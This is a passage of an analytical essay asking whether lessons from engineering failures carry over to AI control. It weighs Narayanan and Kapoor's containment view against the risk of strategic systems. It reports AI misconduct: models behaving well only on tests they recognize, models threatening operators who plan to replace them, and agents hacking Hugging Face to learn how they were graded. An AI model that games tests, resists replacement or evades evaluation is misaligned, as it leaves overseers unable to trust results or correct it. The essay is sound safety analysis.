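The step from the third premise to the fourth also has a gap. A system can have goals without a model of its operators, as some flight controllers and recommenders do by Kenton and colleagues' test. To show that the comparison fails even for systems without goals, we need a simpler example, such as the rule that sells after every fall in price. A market full of such rules can still collapse. The large seller's program of 2010 comes close to being this simple, since its only goal, much like a thermostat's, was to hold a fixed target, in this case a share of trading volume.

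The word "before" may still seem questionable if agency has no starting point. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues described four characteristics that tend to make an algorithmic system more agentic, each a matter of degree. The table applies them to four systems, and some of the ratings are debatable.

| System | Works out for itself how to reach a goal | Acts without a person in between | Pursues a measurable objective | Plans over a long period |
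| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling program of 2010 | Hardly | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Adaptive flight controller | Partly | Yes | Strongly | No |
| Recommender | Largely | Yes | Strongly | Only if trained for long-run results |
| Language-model agent | Largely | Often | Depends on the task | Often |

Chan and colleagues are probably right that no threshold separates agents from tools. But people can agree that a system is not yet an agent without agreeing on exactly where agency begins. The selling program is near the bottom in three of the four columns, yet the assumptions of independent surroundings and additive safety already fail for it.

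It scores high only on acting without human intervention. This characteristic seems to matter most for the early failures because it lets a system's output come back as input before anyone can step in. A company that watched only for signs of goals and planning would miss it.

### Contained failures and well-documented ones

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that people can contain AI's failures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They are skeptical both of relying on an AI's good values and of having a person approve everything it does. They list many controls between these extremes, including circuit breakers, fail-safes, reversible actions, and limiting a program's access to what its task requires.

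They also expect organizations to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot asked to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat social media as a hard case. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a recommender is much harder to attribute, and researchers still disagree about how much there is. Yet an ordinary recommender is about as indifferent to oversight as a bridge, so indifference isn't enough for containment. Someone also has to notice the failure, trace it and be able to reverse it. On X, switching the algorithm off did not undo the effects of switching it on.

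A deeper problem is that contained failures may be easier to study. Investigators could reconstruct the 2010 crash second by second because the exchange kept good records and the market was still there afterward. Arup could experiment on the Millennium Bridge because the bridge survived and its owners could close it. Investigators have much less to examine when a failure goes unnoticed or never ends.

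The bias could be large. Suppose people contain half of all failures, and investigators document 90 percent of the contained ones but only 30 percent of the others. Out of 100 failures, the record would include 45 contained cases and 15 others. A reader would conclude that people contain three-quarters of failures rather than half.

Some selection works the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. Journalists prefer disasters, and few reported on the many limit states in US shares that ended without a trading pause. The record may well exaggerate the danger of sudden failures as a result.

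The bias toward contained cases should be worst for slow failures. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, review work that distinguishes a decisive loss of control, which is quick and obvious, from an accumulative one, which builds up over years. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay that shares its title with Leveson's best-known book, describes loss of control as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle. Such a process has no obvious point at which to open an inquiry. The fifth premise is well supported for failures that end within hours, but largely untested for gradual changes in what people read, believe or delegate to machines.

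### When the system anticipates its overseers

Computer security has long had a version of the sixth premise. In a 1995 paper on cryptographic protocols, Ross Anderson and Roger Needham contrasted programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance, with programming Satan's computer, where an opponent makes them go wrong at the worst possible moment. Writers who compare AI safety with security, such as the one who imagined a bridge that looks for its own cracks, regard programming against an opponent as a different job. On this view, every failure in the trading, recommender and flight cases is the kind that happens on Murphy's computer.

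If agency comes in degrees, some systems fall between Murphy and Satan. We can model one such system by keeping the even odds and 1 percent rate of misbehavior from Kovařík and colleagues' example, but supposing that a misaligned AI recognizes only some tests and behaves perfectly in those. The table shows how many tests without misbehavior would bring the chance that the AI is misaligned below 1 percent.

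| Share of tests it recognizes | Clean tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 460 |
| 50 percent | About 920 |
| 90 percent | About 4,600 |
| 99 percent | About 46,000 |
| All | No number is enough |

If the share is r, the number of tests grows roughly as 1/(1−r), just as the sound from a loudspeaker grows with the loop gain. In every row but the last, the change is one of degree, and a company could make up for it by running more tests or disguising them better. In the last row neither remedy works, and the company can't tell from a clean run which row it is in.

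However, a system can recognize a test without being strategic. Volkswagen's software recognized the standard emissions test, but researchers exposed the excess pollution by measuring it on the road. A fixed trick like this fails once inspectors change the test, whereas a strategic system could expect a road test and prepare for it. The sixth premise is therefore too broad, because the important change comes when a system can anticipate checks it hasn't encountered.

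Where the strategy comes from matters less. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that language models that resort to blackmail in experiments are reproducing what people do when power is very unequal. It sees the main risk of highly capable AI in its role as an "endogenous amplifier" of human intelligence, power and contradictions, rather than in adversarial intent. This connects the closed-loop view to the debate about strategy, and it may be right about the cause. But if a model responds with a threat when an operator plans to replace it, the operator has the same problem whether the model copied the tactic or devised it.

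In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that defenders have advantages because they can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place several defenses outside the model. These are good reasons for hope. Their argument about earning trust in less important work is weaker here because it repeats the first premise. A system that behaves well in small jobs to get bigger ones would pass every stage.

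Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident that AI is easy to control. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* maintained that controlling AI without aligning it was possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Hundreds of OpenAI's agents later gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. A year after the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem".

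Security practitioners mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers saw a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree with both. They think that known controls would have prevented the attack but that more capable agents will need better ones. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They would still put extra money into control before alignment.

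The incident counts against a simple reading of the sixth premise. These agents were not indifferent to oversight, since they were after the grading, yet by this account ordinary controls could have contained them. The incident doesn't establish that they predicted how OpenAI would respond. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that such agents are still bad at hiding their traces, which places them somewhere in the middle of the table.

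Strategic behavior therefore affects testing and containment differently. A clean test record loses all its value once a system recognizes every test. Withholding network access or capping orders still works on a strategic system, provided the system can't remove the restriction or persuade someone else to. Bank employees know about the auditors, and banks manage this with divided duties and surprise inspections. But banks have an advantage over AI companies, because their employees aren't copies of one another and rarely all find the same loophole at once.

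Safety engineers have been careful about this boundary. Barrett and colleagues leave alignment outside their framework and call the framework's use on AI with human-level or greater general abilities an open question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which recommends Leveson's approach for AI, acknowledges that her model will always represent only part of a system. With an indifferent machine, a hazard that analysts overlooked causes harm only if circumstances happen to bring it about, whereas a strategic machine might seek it out.

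The main remaining disagreement is about how much time engineers will have to learn. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor and predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it can't do. They answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a better design would not remove them. But Narayanan also says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement.

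In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, where the two sides set out what they share, the researchers who expect superintelligence say that progress will be continuous but will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Engineers will have many clumsy failures to learn from if systems take ten years to go from recognizing half of their tests to recognizing nearly all of them, but may see only one or two if it takes a few months.
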